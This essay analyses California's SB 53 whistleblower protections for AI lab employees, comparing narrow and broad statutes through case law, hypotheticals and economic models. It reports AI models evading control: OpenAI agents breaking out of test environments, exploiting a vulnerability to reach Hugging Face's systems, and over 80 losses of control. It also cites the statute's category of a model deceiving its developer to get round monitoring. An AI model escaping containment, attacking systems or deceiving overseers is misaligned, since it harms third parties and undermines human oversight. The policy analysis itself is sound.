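# What narrowly scoped whistleblower statutes predict about AI lab safety reporting

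## What whistleblower laws do and why AI labs pose a new question

A whistleblower, in the usual legal sense, is an employee who reports an employer's misconduct or illegal activity, which is roughly the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*. Employers in the United States can usually dismiss workers without giving a reason, so reporting something embarrassing is risky. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by making it unlawful to punish a worker for making a protected report.

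Since January 2026, California has had such a law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. It protects certain employees who report breaches of the act. It also protects them when they warn of a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger could be catastrophic. Gantt's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* summarises that threshold as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Most trouble inside a laboratory looks much smaller than that when someone first notices it, and the worry is that staff will keep quiet about it. Because SB 53 is new, most of the evidence on that worry comes from older laws about fraud and public danger.

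### An accountant and some false invoices

Suppose an accountant at a publicly traded company finds invoices for sales that never happened, which inflate the company's reported revenue, and tells her manager. A month later the company fires her. Whether a court can help her depends on whom the law protects, what kinds of reports it covers, who must receive them, and what remedy it provides.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 settles all of this for the accountant. Congress passed it after the energy company Enron collapsed. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), outside lawyers had advised Enron that existing law generally did not forbid its attempts to silence whistleblowers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that receives complaints under the act, reproduces the relevant section in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*. The section applies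 to employees of publicly traded companies, so it covers the accountant but generally would not cover a friend doing the same job at a family-owned firm. It protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" to be one of several listed kinds of fraud or a breach of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. If the invoices turn out to have an innocent explanation, the accountant is still protected as long as someone with similar knowledge could have believed the same thing.

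Telling her manager was enough. She could also have gone to anyone at the company with authority to investigate misconduct, to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, or to a member of Congress, but not to a newspaper. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. She has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, and if the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to federal court.

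A report that meets a law's conditions is a *protected disclosure*, and punishing someone for making it is unlawful. Such punishment is called *retaliation*, which includes demotion, threats and harassment as well as dismissal. A law's *scope* is the set of subjects that a protected report can be about. If the accountant had complained about blocked fire exits, Sarbanes-Oxley would not have protected her, however sound her complaint or however badly the company treated her. She would have needed a workplace-safety statute.

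### Protection and payment

At best, after months or years of litigation, Sarbanes-Oxley puts the accountant back where she would have been if she had kept quiet. It pays her nothing for the information. A law that offers only this protection is an *anti-retaliation law*. A *reward programme* gives people a financial reason to report by paying them a share of the money the government recovers. A surge of tips under a scheme that pays millions is therefore weak evidence of what protection alone would do.

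The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, both rewards whistleblowers and protects them from retaliation. Section 922 directs the SEC to pay them between 10 and 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The same section lets whistleblowers who suffer retaliation sue for twice their lost pay, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC, so it does not protect an accountant who told only her manager.

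The False Claims Act is far older. It dates to 1863 and was a response to fraud by defence contractors during the Civil War, according to the Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act*. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim to the government owes three times the government's losses plus a penalty. Private citizens may sue on the government's behalf (a "qui tam" suit) and keep part of the recovery, up to 30 per cent if the government declines to take over the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam*. An employer who retaliates incurs additional liability. The accountant would use this law if her company had sent its false invoices to the Pentagon.

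The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). It protects them from retaliation but gives them no share of the proceeds. *The Whistleblower Protection Act*, another overview from the same service, sets out the statutory wording, which extends well beyond fraud. A civil servant may report a breach of any law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A report of such a danger need not allege that anyone broke a law, and the statute sets no minimum number of casualties.

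### OpenAI's exit agreements

Congress wrote none of these laws with AI researchers in mind, and a dispute at OpenAI in May 2024 drew attention to how little they offered such people. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that departing employees faced an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Employees who refused to sign, or who broke the terms after signing, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this was probably worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says he had nearly $2 million at stake, while Gantt gives about $1.7 million.

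Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then published a second report, based on leaked company documents, which according to Gizmodo showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms. A day later, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It released most of them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

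So nobody seems to have lost any equity. But Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's retreat did not change the law, and that another lab could still propose the same terms. They add that the threat of a lawsuit can deter someone even when it would probably fail. This is a *chilling effect*, in which people stay silent about things they may lawfully report because they are unsure the law will protect them.

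### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

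The letter's signatories addressed their demands to companies, not legislators. They wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to stop using vested benefits to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous channel through which staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture in which staff could raise them publicly. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information publicly after other routes had failed. They conceded that trade secrets deserve protection, and that employees should try an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed.

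They went to the companies because the law could not help them. Ordinary whistleblower protections, they wrote, "focus on illegal activity", and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

That diagnosis was largely correct under the law at the time. California, home to most of the leading labs, has a strong general whistleblower statute, but *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the statute protects only reports of a violation of some law or regulation. LawAI also describes the law on trade secrets, which include nearly everything worth reporting at an AI lab. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who warned about something dangerous but legal therefore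 risked being fired and sued.

A serious danger would more often be legal in AI than in most industries, because legislators have written few rules about AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may well be risky without violating any existing law. In a more detailed example from Bullock and Arnold, a routine internal test finds that a new model, with some coaxing past its safeguards, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its rivals, the company adds protections that its own staff think users can easily get around, misdescribes the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think a determined prosecutor might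 find a charge that sticks after a disaster. But an employee deciding whether to report the danger beforehand can't be sure that any charge would hold up, and at the time they wrote, it was doubtful that the employee would have had any legal recourse after being fired.

The OpenAI staff who went to a regulator that summer had to raise the problem indirectly. They filed a complaint with the SEC about their contracts, since the SEC has rules about gagging witnesses but none about dangerous models. According to National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), the complaint alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made employees waive the rewards that Congress had meant for whistleblowers. Grassley (2024), a Republican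 senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman in August to ask whether OpenAI had changed the agreements. In May 2025 he introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress had not passed by August 2026.

### Narrow against broad, and narrow against none

SB 53 closes part of this gap. For dangers that break no law, it offers *catastrophe-only protection*, which covers a report only if the risk is above the catastrophic threshold. Grassley's bill would instead protect warnings of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, which is close to the protection federal civil servants have had for decades. The two approaches differ most in how they treat *early warning signs*, meaning evidence of a problem that appears before anyone can show serious harm, a clear violation or a catastrophic risk.

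Sayidali and colleagues describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. The employee would have found it hard to defend a forecast of fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage based on a weak test environment, yet a regulator would want to hear about that weakness early.

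The question is whether a law that protects only reports of catastrophic risks leads to fewer reports of early warning signs than a broader law would. SB 53 could have this effect and still be better than no law at all. As a hypothetical example, suppose ten engineers each notice something troubling but far from catastrophic. If two would report it with no AI-specific law, three under the narrow law, and six under a broad law, then the narrow law adds one report but produces three fewer than the broad law would.

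There are decent reasons to expect the narrow law to work better than no law. LawAI argues that a new statute makes reporting more visible and less uncertain, so even people already covered by older law may be more likely to come forward. Gantt calls SB 53 a step in the right direction but still expects many would-be whistleblowers to stay silent because they cannot tell whether the law permits their disclosure. Less plausibly, the law could lead to fewer early warnings than having no law, if staff take the catastrophic threshold to mean that reports of anything smaller are unprotected. They would be partly wrong, because California's general statute still protects reports of ordinary violations of law at any scale.

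The distinction also limits which evidence is useful. If people report more after a state adopts its first whistleblower statute, that is evidence on whether some protection is better than none. To measure the effect of a narrow scope, researchers need to compare what employees did under two laws of different scope, or under one law before and after a court or legislature changed its scope.

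## What California's frontier AI law protects and what it leaves out

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large. The list has probably grown since.

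Staff at these companies can make a protected disclosure in two distinct ways, called here the *violation track* and the *danger track*.

On the violation track, any employee may report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute, protects these reports in every industry. SB 53 (full text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) leaves section 1102.5 intact and adds to the laws that an AI company can break.

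SB 53 created the danger track, which lets employees report a danger without alleging a violation. Only covered employees can use it, and they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. The track does not cover a danger that is lawful and less than catastrophic, even if it is well documented.

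The violation track was of little use to AI safety staff until 2026, when SB 53 gave frontier developers new legal duties. A large frontier developer must now publish, and comply with, a frontier AI framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report on each new model it releases and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell that office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.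 Employees who report a breach of any of these duties are protected, even if they don't work in safety.

Bommasani and colleagues worried that a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. California's law now makes that a violation if the company is large enough.

### Who counts as a covered employee

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

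- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm.
- The company loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

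The definition is hard to apply to actual jobs. On a broad reading described by LawAI, anyone with some responsibility for information security qualifies, because the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it costs the company money. On a narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only the part of it that works on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way are probably covered, but that a court may have to decide.

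SB 53 defines a critical safety incident twice, in the Labor Code to protect staff and in the Business and Professions Code to set what companies must report. Theft of model weights counts under the Labor Code definition if it causes loss of property, but under the other definition only if it causes death or bodily injury.

The duty to inform staff might clear up some of the doubt. A frontier developer must either post a notice of these rights in the workplace or send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year, which the employee must acknowledge. A company that sends written notices has to decide who gets one. An engineer who receives a notice can cite it later, but an engineer who doesn't may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that they can't use the danger track.

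### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition has several parts, and a danger has to satisfy all of them.

The harm must come from a single incident and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A fall in share value doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

That incident must involve the model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The act also excludes some risks, including those from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form and those from lawful activity of the federal government.

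Finally, the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the act doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. The size of the possible harm therefore matters much more than the expected harm. Suppose one engineer sees a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would kill 5,000 people, and another sees a near certainty of one that would kill or seriously injure 45. The expected toll is about 100 in the first case and 45 in the second. The first engineer has a decent claim to the danger track if a court accepts 2 per cent as material. The second has none because 45 casualties fall below the act's threshold, although most regulators would act on that warning first.

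An engineer who turns out to be wrong can still have protection, like the accountant with the false invoices. But it is strange to ask a witness to forecast casualties from a worrying test result, when the accountant only has to recognise fraud.

### Six hard cases

The table gives a reading of how six warnings would fare on each track. The reasons follow.

| Warning | Violation track | Danger track |
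|---|---|---|
| An accident that could kill 49 people | Only if the company is also breaking a law | No by the letter, often yes in practice |
| Hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents | Only if the company is also breaking a law | No |
| A very large cyberattack that a person directs | Unclear | No |
| Managers cut safety tests short, against the published framework | Yes, at a large developer | Only if the danger is catastrophic |
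| A contract red-teamer's warning | No | No |
| An employee foresees the July 2026 Hugging Face incident | Unclear | Unclear |

LawAI uses the example of 49 deaths to show how arbitrary the cut-off is, since the wording suggests that 49 deaths are not bad enough to raise with the government. The example is a little unfair to the act, because the threshold adds deaths and serious injuries together, and an accident that kills 49 people will usually seriously injure at least two more. The real gap is in smaller dangers, such as one that threatens a dozen people. LawAI notes that New York's general law covers a risk of significant harm to even one person.

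The law's danger track leaves out harm spread across separate incidents, such as LawAI's example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through different channels at different times. A chatbot whose advice leads vulnerable users to hurt themselves would be excluded for the same reason, and also because bad advice isn't one of the three kinds of model behavior that count. Child safety has the same problem. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, a warning like hers falls outside the danger track, so to get protection she would have had to point to a law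 that the company was breaking.

A cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk under the law only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs the model, the protection for reporting dangers doesn't apply, however much damage the attack could do. (Weapons are different, since a model that helps a person build one does count.) In an example from Bullock and Arnold, a company misdescribes a test showing that users can get its model to carry out serious cyberattacks. The law's new ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk wouldn't cover this, because a person directs the attacks. An employee reporting it would have to argue that the company lied about complying with its framework, which works only if the framework covers that kind of misuse. It is unclear whether a company's published promises bind it where they go beyond the statute's definition of catastrophic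 risk.

If a large developer commits in its framework to certain tests before release and managers skip them, any employee can report it without estimating casualties, as the act's sponsors hoped. But the act only requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" a list of topics. It doesn't require any particular test, so a vague framework is hard to violate. A company can also rewrite its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so an employee who sees a test dropped may not know whether the company has broken its framework or changed it. The framework requirement doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers.

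AI companies often hire outside contractors as red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find out how it fails. Neither track covers these contractors, though LawAI suggests that one who works full-time for a single company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are really an employee. Contractors can still report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, because the act lets any member of the public do so. But the office is required to review reports from developers and not those from the public, and nothing in the act stops the company from ending the contractor's engagement.

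In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. A security engineer who had foreseen this would probably count as a covered employee, and the models' conduct would fit the act well, since it involved both evading control and an unsupervised attack. The scale of the danger would be harder to establish. A reasonable person might have believed that models with strong hacking skills could cause a billion dollars in damage, but a company's lawyers would readily dispute that forecast. Whether the engineer could instead report a violation under the act would depend on what OpenAI had promised in its framework about isolating its tests, and on what else the law forbade.

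### The eighty incidents in California's suit

The July incident was one of many. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), Bonta writes that OpenAI had recently admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

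Measured by harm done, probably all of the incidents fell below the catastrophic threshold. At Hugging Face the agents reached five customer datasets, and the platform found no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications affected. The other intrusions Bonta describes include attacks on code databases, information websites, foreign government databases holding health records, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. These are serious, but Bonta's summary mentions no deaths, injuries or damage near a billion dollars. Outsiders can't make an exact count because more than 50 of the incidents are undisclosed and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details.

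State officials also seem to think that SB 53 did not require the incidents to be reported. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) relays Politico's reporting that the Hugging Face incident triggered no disclosure duty under the law and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recently reported ones (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026), which suggests that the current definition does not.

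But a company mostly has to report harm that has already happened, whereas the danger track lets an employee warn of harm that is only foreseeable. Some of the 80 incidents could therefore satisfy the danger track even if none triggered the duty to report. Someone who had watched the twentieth escape might argue that the escape itself was trivial but proved the company couldn't contain models able to do far worse. Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". A person who believes that would have little trouble meeting the catastrophic threshold. But a judge might reason that if 80 escapes had hurt nobody, the eighty-first was unlikely to kill 50 people.

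The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, not SB 53. If Bonta is right that OpenAI's testing was unlawful on those grounds, then an employee who warned about it in June was reporting a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 would protect the warning without any casualty threshold. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the testing was unlawful at the time, months before the Attorney General reached that conclusion, and few engineers would connect a badly isolated server with public nuisance law.

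No court has yet tested these allegations, and even if true, they aren't evidence of a chilling effect. Bonta says that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs of escape and learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. If nobody noticed the signs, a better whistleblower law would have made no difference. Nothing so far shows that an employee noticed them, wanted to warn someone and kept quiet for lack of protection.

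### How narrow the law really is

Critics think the whistleblower provisions are close to useless for the people most likely to need them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law protects employees only if they report a problem that has already hurt someone or warn of a rogue AI that could cause a catastrophe. It concludes that many well-known insiders could have been lawfully fired for speaking out even if the law had been in force. Several early supporters of the bill expressed regret about the final version.

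The description is fair to the danger track but too harsh as a summary of the statute. It leaves out the violation track, under which a false statement or a skipped test is enough even if nobody has been hurt, and the weapons pathway, which involves no rogue AI. The complaint about the insiders is partly justified, because many of them spoke to the public and SB 53 doesn't protect that either.

The critics have a stronger case about the amendments, although not every amendment narrowed the bill. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version covered contractors as well as employees and set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. The version in the committee's later analysis covered only employees and lowered the threshold to 50. Lawmakers therefore made the danger track easier to satisfy but available to fewer people. At that point, Anthropic supported the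 bill, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet said they would oppose it unless it changed.

I'd put the loss of the contractors above the threshold itself.

An employee can at least argue that the threshold is met, but a contractor can't. LawAI also objects that the act does more to get critical safety incidents reported than to prevent them. An employee who warns that one might happen, even through internal channels, gets no protection for that warning alone.

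Defenders of the law reasonably reply that the violation track covers much of what critics want the danger track to cover. LawAI, despite its criticisms, counts this as the act's major success. A large developer's framework must cover how it secures unreleased weights, how it reviews safety measures before using a model extensively in-house, and how it handles the risk that a model will get around oversight. Many early warning signs concern one of these. A report that a test environment leaks is a forecast on the danger track, but it is a report of a violation if the framework promises an isolated environment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The state therefore needs ordinary employees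 to use the violation track.

The weakness of the reply is that the company writes the framework, and can include dozens of specific promises for staff to hold it to or almost none. The company can also revise the framework after an embarrassment. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August because of the breakouts. On balance, the law is a good deal broader than its catastrophic threshold suggests for employees who work at a large developer with a specific framework and know what is in it. For everyone else, it is about as narrow as the critics say.

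### Penalties and the Attorney General's summary

Under section 1102.5, a company that retaliates faces a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, which a business with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. SB 53 sets no fine of its own for retaliation, but it does set one of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident. The maximum fine for skipping a safety test that the framework requires is therefore a hundred times the maximum for firing the engineer who reported it.

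Besides the fine, the act deters retaliation by letting employees sue for damages. A court can award legal fees and order the company to undo the retaliation while the case is pending. When considering such an order, the court must take into account the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The burden of proof also favours the employee.

From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary, anonymized and aggregated, of the reports that covered employees have made under the act. It will be the first official data on how staff use the law, and it will be easy to misread. The summary only has to cover reports from covered employees that the Attorney General's office has reviewed. It may therefore leave out warnings to a manager or a federal agency, as well as reports that other staff make under section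 1102.5. A low number could mean that little is going wrong, that managers fix problems when staff raise them, or that staff are afraid to report. The act doesn't require the summary to separate reports of violations from warnings of danger, though that breakdown would be the most useful for assessing the threshold.

### Proposed changes, and the laws in New York and Illinois

SB 53 had not changed by mid-November 2026, when Moses (2026) listed the state's AI safety laws in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The newer laws on that list deal with outside auditors. There has been plenty of pressure to amend SB 53, some of it from OpenAI, which had opposed the bill. In August the company asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its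 confidential information. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major lab to ask for changes. The request, as Constantin reports it, did not concern whistleblowers.

Newsom's officials published their recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes state-set safety standards with independent testing, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and a power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. None of the headline proposals deals with staff protection.

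Wider incident reporting would still help staff. If the law required companies to report every loss of control, concealing one would be a violation, and any employee could report it without estimating casualties. Most of the 80 incidents would move from the danger track to the violation track. The change might also protect more employees, since the act defines covered employees by their responsibility for critical safety incidents. But if lawmakers amend only the definition in the Business and Professions Code, the Labor Code will keep the old one and the same people will be covered. Either way, the threshold for reporting lawful dangers would stay the same.

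New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, credits SB 53 with inspiring both. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It doesn't list whistleblower protection, so it's unclear whether New York or Illinois added any whistleblower terms of their own. This matters less in New York, where the general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger to the public. California's Labor Code governs only people whose employment contract is under California law. An engineer in a lab's New York office may therefore be protected when giving a warning that a San Francisco colleague would have to give without protection.

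## How limited protection could silence early warnings

The argument that SB 53 will discourage early warnings runs as follows:

1. Employees weigh what a report will cost them, and report less often when it costs more.
2. That cost depends partly on whether a court would later find that the law covered the report, because someone who loses her job over an uncovered report gets nothing back.
3. An early warning sign looks less likely to qualify than a late one, because the harm is smaller, less certain or further off.
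4. So a narrow scope loses early reports first, including some that the law does protect.

An employee has to guess what the law covers and may underestimate its protection. An engineer with a well-supported report of a violation, which the law covers, may still keep quiet if all she remembers about the law is the figure of 50 casualties.

LawAI makes this argument about SB 53. It calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and notes that AI risks are so new and uncertain that an employee can rarely work out what harm would follow. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), two whistleblower lawyers go further and predict that people will continue to stay silent, because of the threshold and because they expect the compensation to be too weak. These are informed predictions, but neither includes data on what employees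 do.

### Free speech and railway sparks

The term "chilling effect" comes from free-speech law, where American judges have used the word "chill" since 1952. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) gives the classic analysis. Courts make mistakes and speakers know it, so a person whose speech is lawful may still keep quiet rather than risk a wrong verdict. If silencing valuable speech is the worse error, the rules should leave a margin by protecting some worthless speech too. A whistleblower's position is a little different, since she fears her employer and worries that the state won't help. But the argument for a margin still applies, so a state that wants to hear about catastrophic dangers may have to protect people who report smaller ones.

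The economic version is less one-sided. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, examined how people behave when they don't know where a court will draw the line, and a companion paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, works through the mathematics. One of their examples is a railway whose sparks can set fire to neighbouring fields. Let x be the amount of risk the railway takes, L(x) the damage it can expect to cause, and F(x) the chance that a court will call that much risk unlawful and make the railway pay for all the damage. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, the railway's incentive to take slightly more risk is

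[1 − F(x*)] · L′(x*) − F′(x*) · L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the damage and the chance of liability rise with x. The first term reflects the chance of getting away with it, which encourages carelessness. The second encourages caution, because a slightly more careful railway is slightly more likely to escape the whole bill. If the second term is larger, the railway takes less risk than it should.

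Railways become too cautious because one that barely exceeds the legal standard must pay for all the damage it causes. When Calfee and Craswell changed the rule so that the railway paid only for damage beyond what the standard allowed, this incentive disappeared, and uncertainty only made railways too careless.

Whistleblower protection is also all-or-nothing. The Merit Systems Protection Board, the federal agency that hears civil servants' retaliation claims, can give a whistleblower no redress if the disclosure fails even one of the legal criteria, according to its report *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010). By analogy, an engineer who isn't sure whether her disclosure would qualify has a reason to wait, because any redress depends on coverage and another month of test results makes coverage a little more likely. Even if she does report in the end, the warning comes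 late.

A vague threshold for protection discourages some people the law means to protect. It also encourages a few engineers whose warnings fall just below it, because they have some chance of protection that a clear one would deny them. It gives little help to an engineer whose warning is far below the threshold, where most early warning signs probably fall.

### An example with invented numbers

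The worth of legal protection to someone deciding whether to report is roughly

chance that the law covers the report × chance of winning if it does × compensation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand engineers each notice the same early warning sign. Anyone who reports it will lose her job, at a cost of $400,000, and a court that finds in her favour will award her the same amount. The engineers think they have an 80 per cent chance of being covered under a broad law and a 20 per cent chance under a narrow one. The personal value they place on getting the warning out is spread evenly from nothing to $800,000, and an engineer reports if that value exceeds her expected loss after compensation. With no legal protection, the 500 engineers who value the warning at more than $400,000 would report.

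| | 5% chance of winning if covered | 50% chance of winning if covered |
|---|---|---|
| Broad law | Protection worth $16,000; 520 report | Protection worth $160,000; 700 report |
| Narrow law | Protection worth $4,000; 505 report | Protection worth $40,000; 550 report |

The broad law makes protection worth four times as much in both columns, but it adds few reports when claimants rarely win. Widening the scope adds 15 reports per thousand engineers if 5 per cent of claimants win and 150 if half do. Real win rates under several older statutes have been closer to 5 per cent. Raising the chance of winning from 5 to 50 per cent also adds fewer reports under the narrow law (45) than under the broad one (180). A legislature that improves only the scope or only the odds gets much less than half the benefit of improving both.

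The lost reports are early ones. If the sign instead came late, with a catastrophe plainly in view, and the engineers put the chance of coverage at 90 per cent under either law, 725 of them would report under both, given even odds of winning.

The example also shows how engineers can withhold reports that the law would protect. Suppose a lawyer would put the chance of coverage under the narrow law at 60 per cent. If the engineers had known this, 650 would have reported. Instead, 100 of them stayed silent because they thought the chance was only 50 per cent.

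Multiplying the chances assumes that people treat uncertainty about the law the same way as uncertainty about the verdict, and they may not. Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of one scenario in which the expected penalty was the same but the source of the uncertainty differed. The students were less willing to comply when the law was vague than when it was clear but poorly enforced, possibly because people interpret vague laws in their own favor. The students were deciding whether to obey a rule, not whether to report someone else. But if the same tendency applies to reporting, an engineer who would rather avoid a fight could use a vague threshold as an excuse to stay silent, and the scope of the law would matter more than multiplying the chances implies.

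### When losing a job costs less

Step 1, on personal cost, has the best evidence. Job loss is one of the most expensive forms of retaliation, and generous unemployment benefits make it less costly. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used sharp increases in these benefits to separate the cost of retaliation from everything else that might prompt a complaint. After the increases, employees filed more workplace-safety complaints about individual facilities with the regulator, and the regulator recorded more violations and imposed more penalties.

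The effects were concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This makes the result more convincing, because if higher benefits had merely coincided with a general rise in complaints, the effect should have appeared in well-run firms too.

But unemployment benefits are a much simpler protection than a whistleblower statute. A dismissed worker can usually collect them within weeks and doesn't have to prove that her employer was punishing her for a report. Compensation under a whistleblower law comes late and often not at all, so the same sum promised by a statute should have a smaller effect. The study also doesn't directly test scope, since the benefits rose for everyone, whatever they had complained about. It shows that what people expect to lose affects whether they report, but not how much the wording of a law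 changes that expectation.

*Whistleblowing*, Bigus and Momsen's (2023) review of the economic literature, describes as robust the evidence that people are less willing to report when they expect reporting to harm them more, though much of that evidence concerns what people say they would do. The review also cites a study by Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, which found that employees were less likely to report a company to outsiders when it gave ordinary staff more unvested stock options. Employees may not want to lose the options, or owning a stake may make them more forgiving. At AI labs, where equity can be most of an employee's wealth, these explanations would be hard to tell apart.

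### What federal employees say stops them

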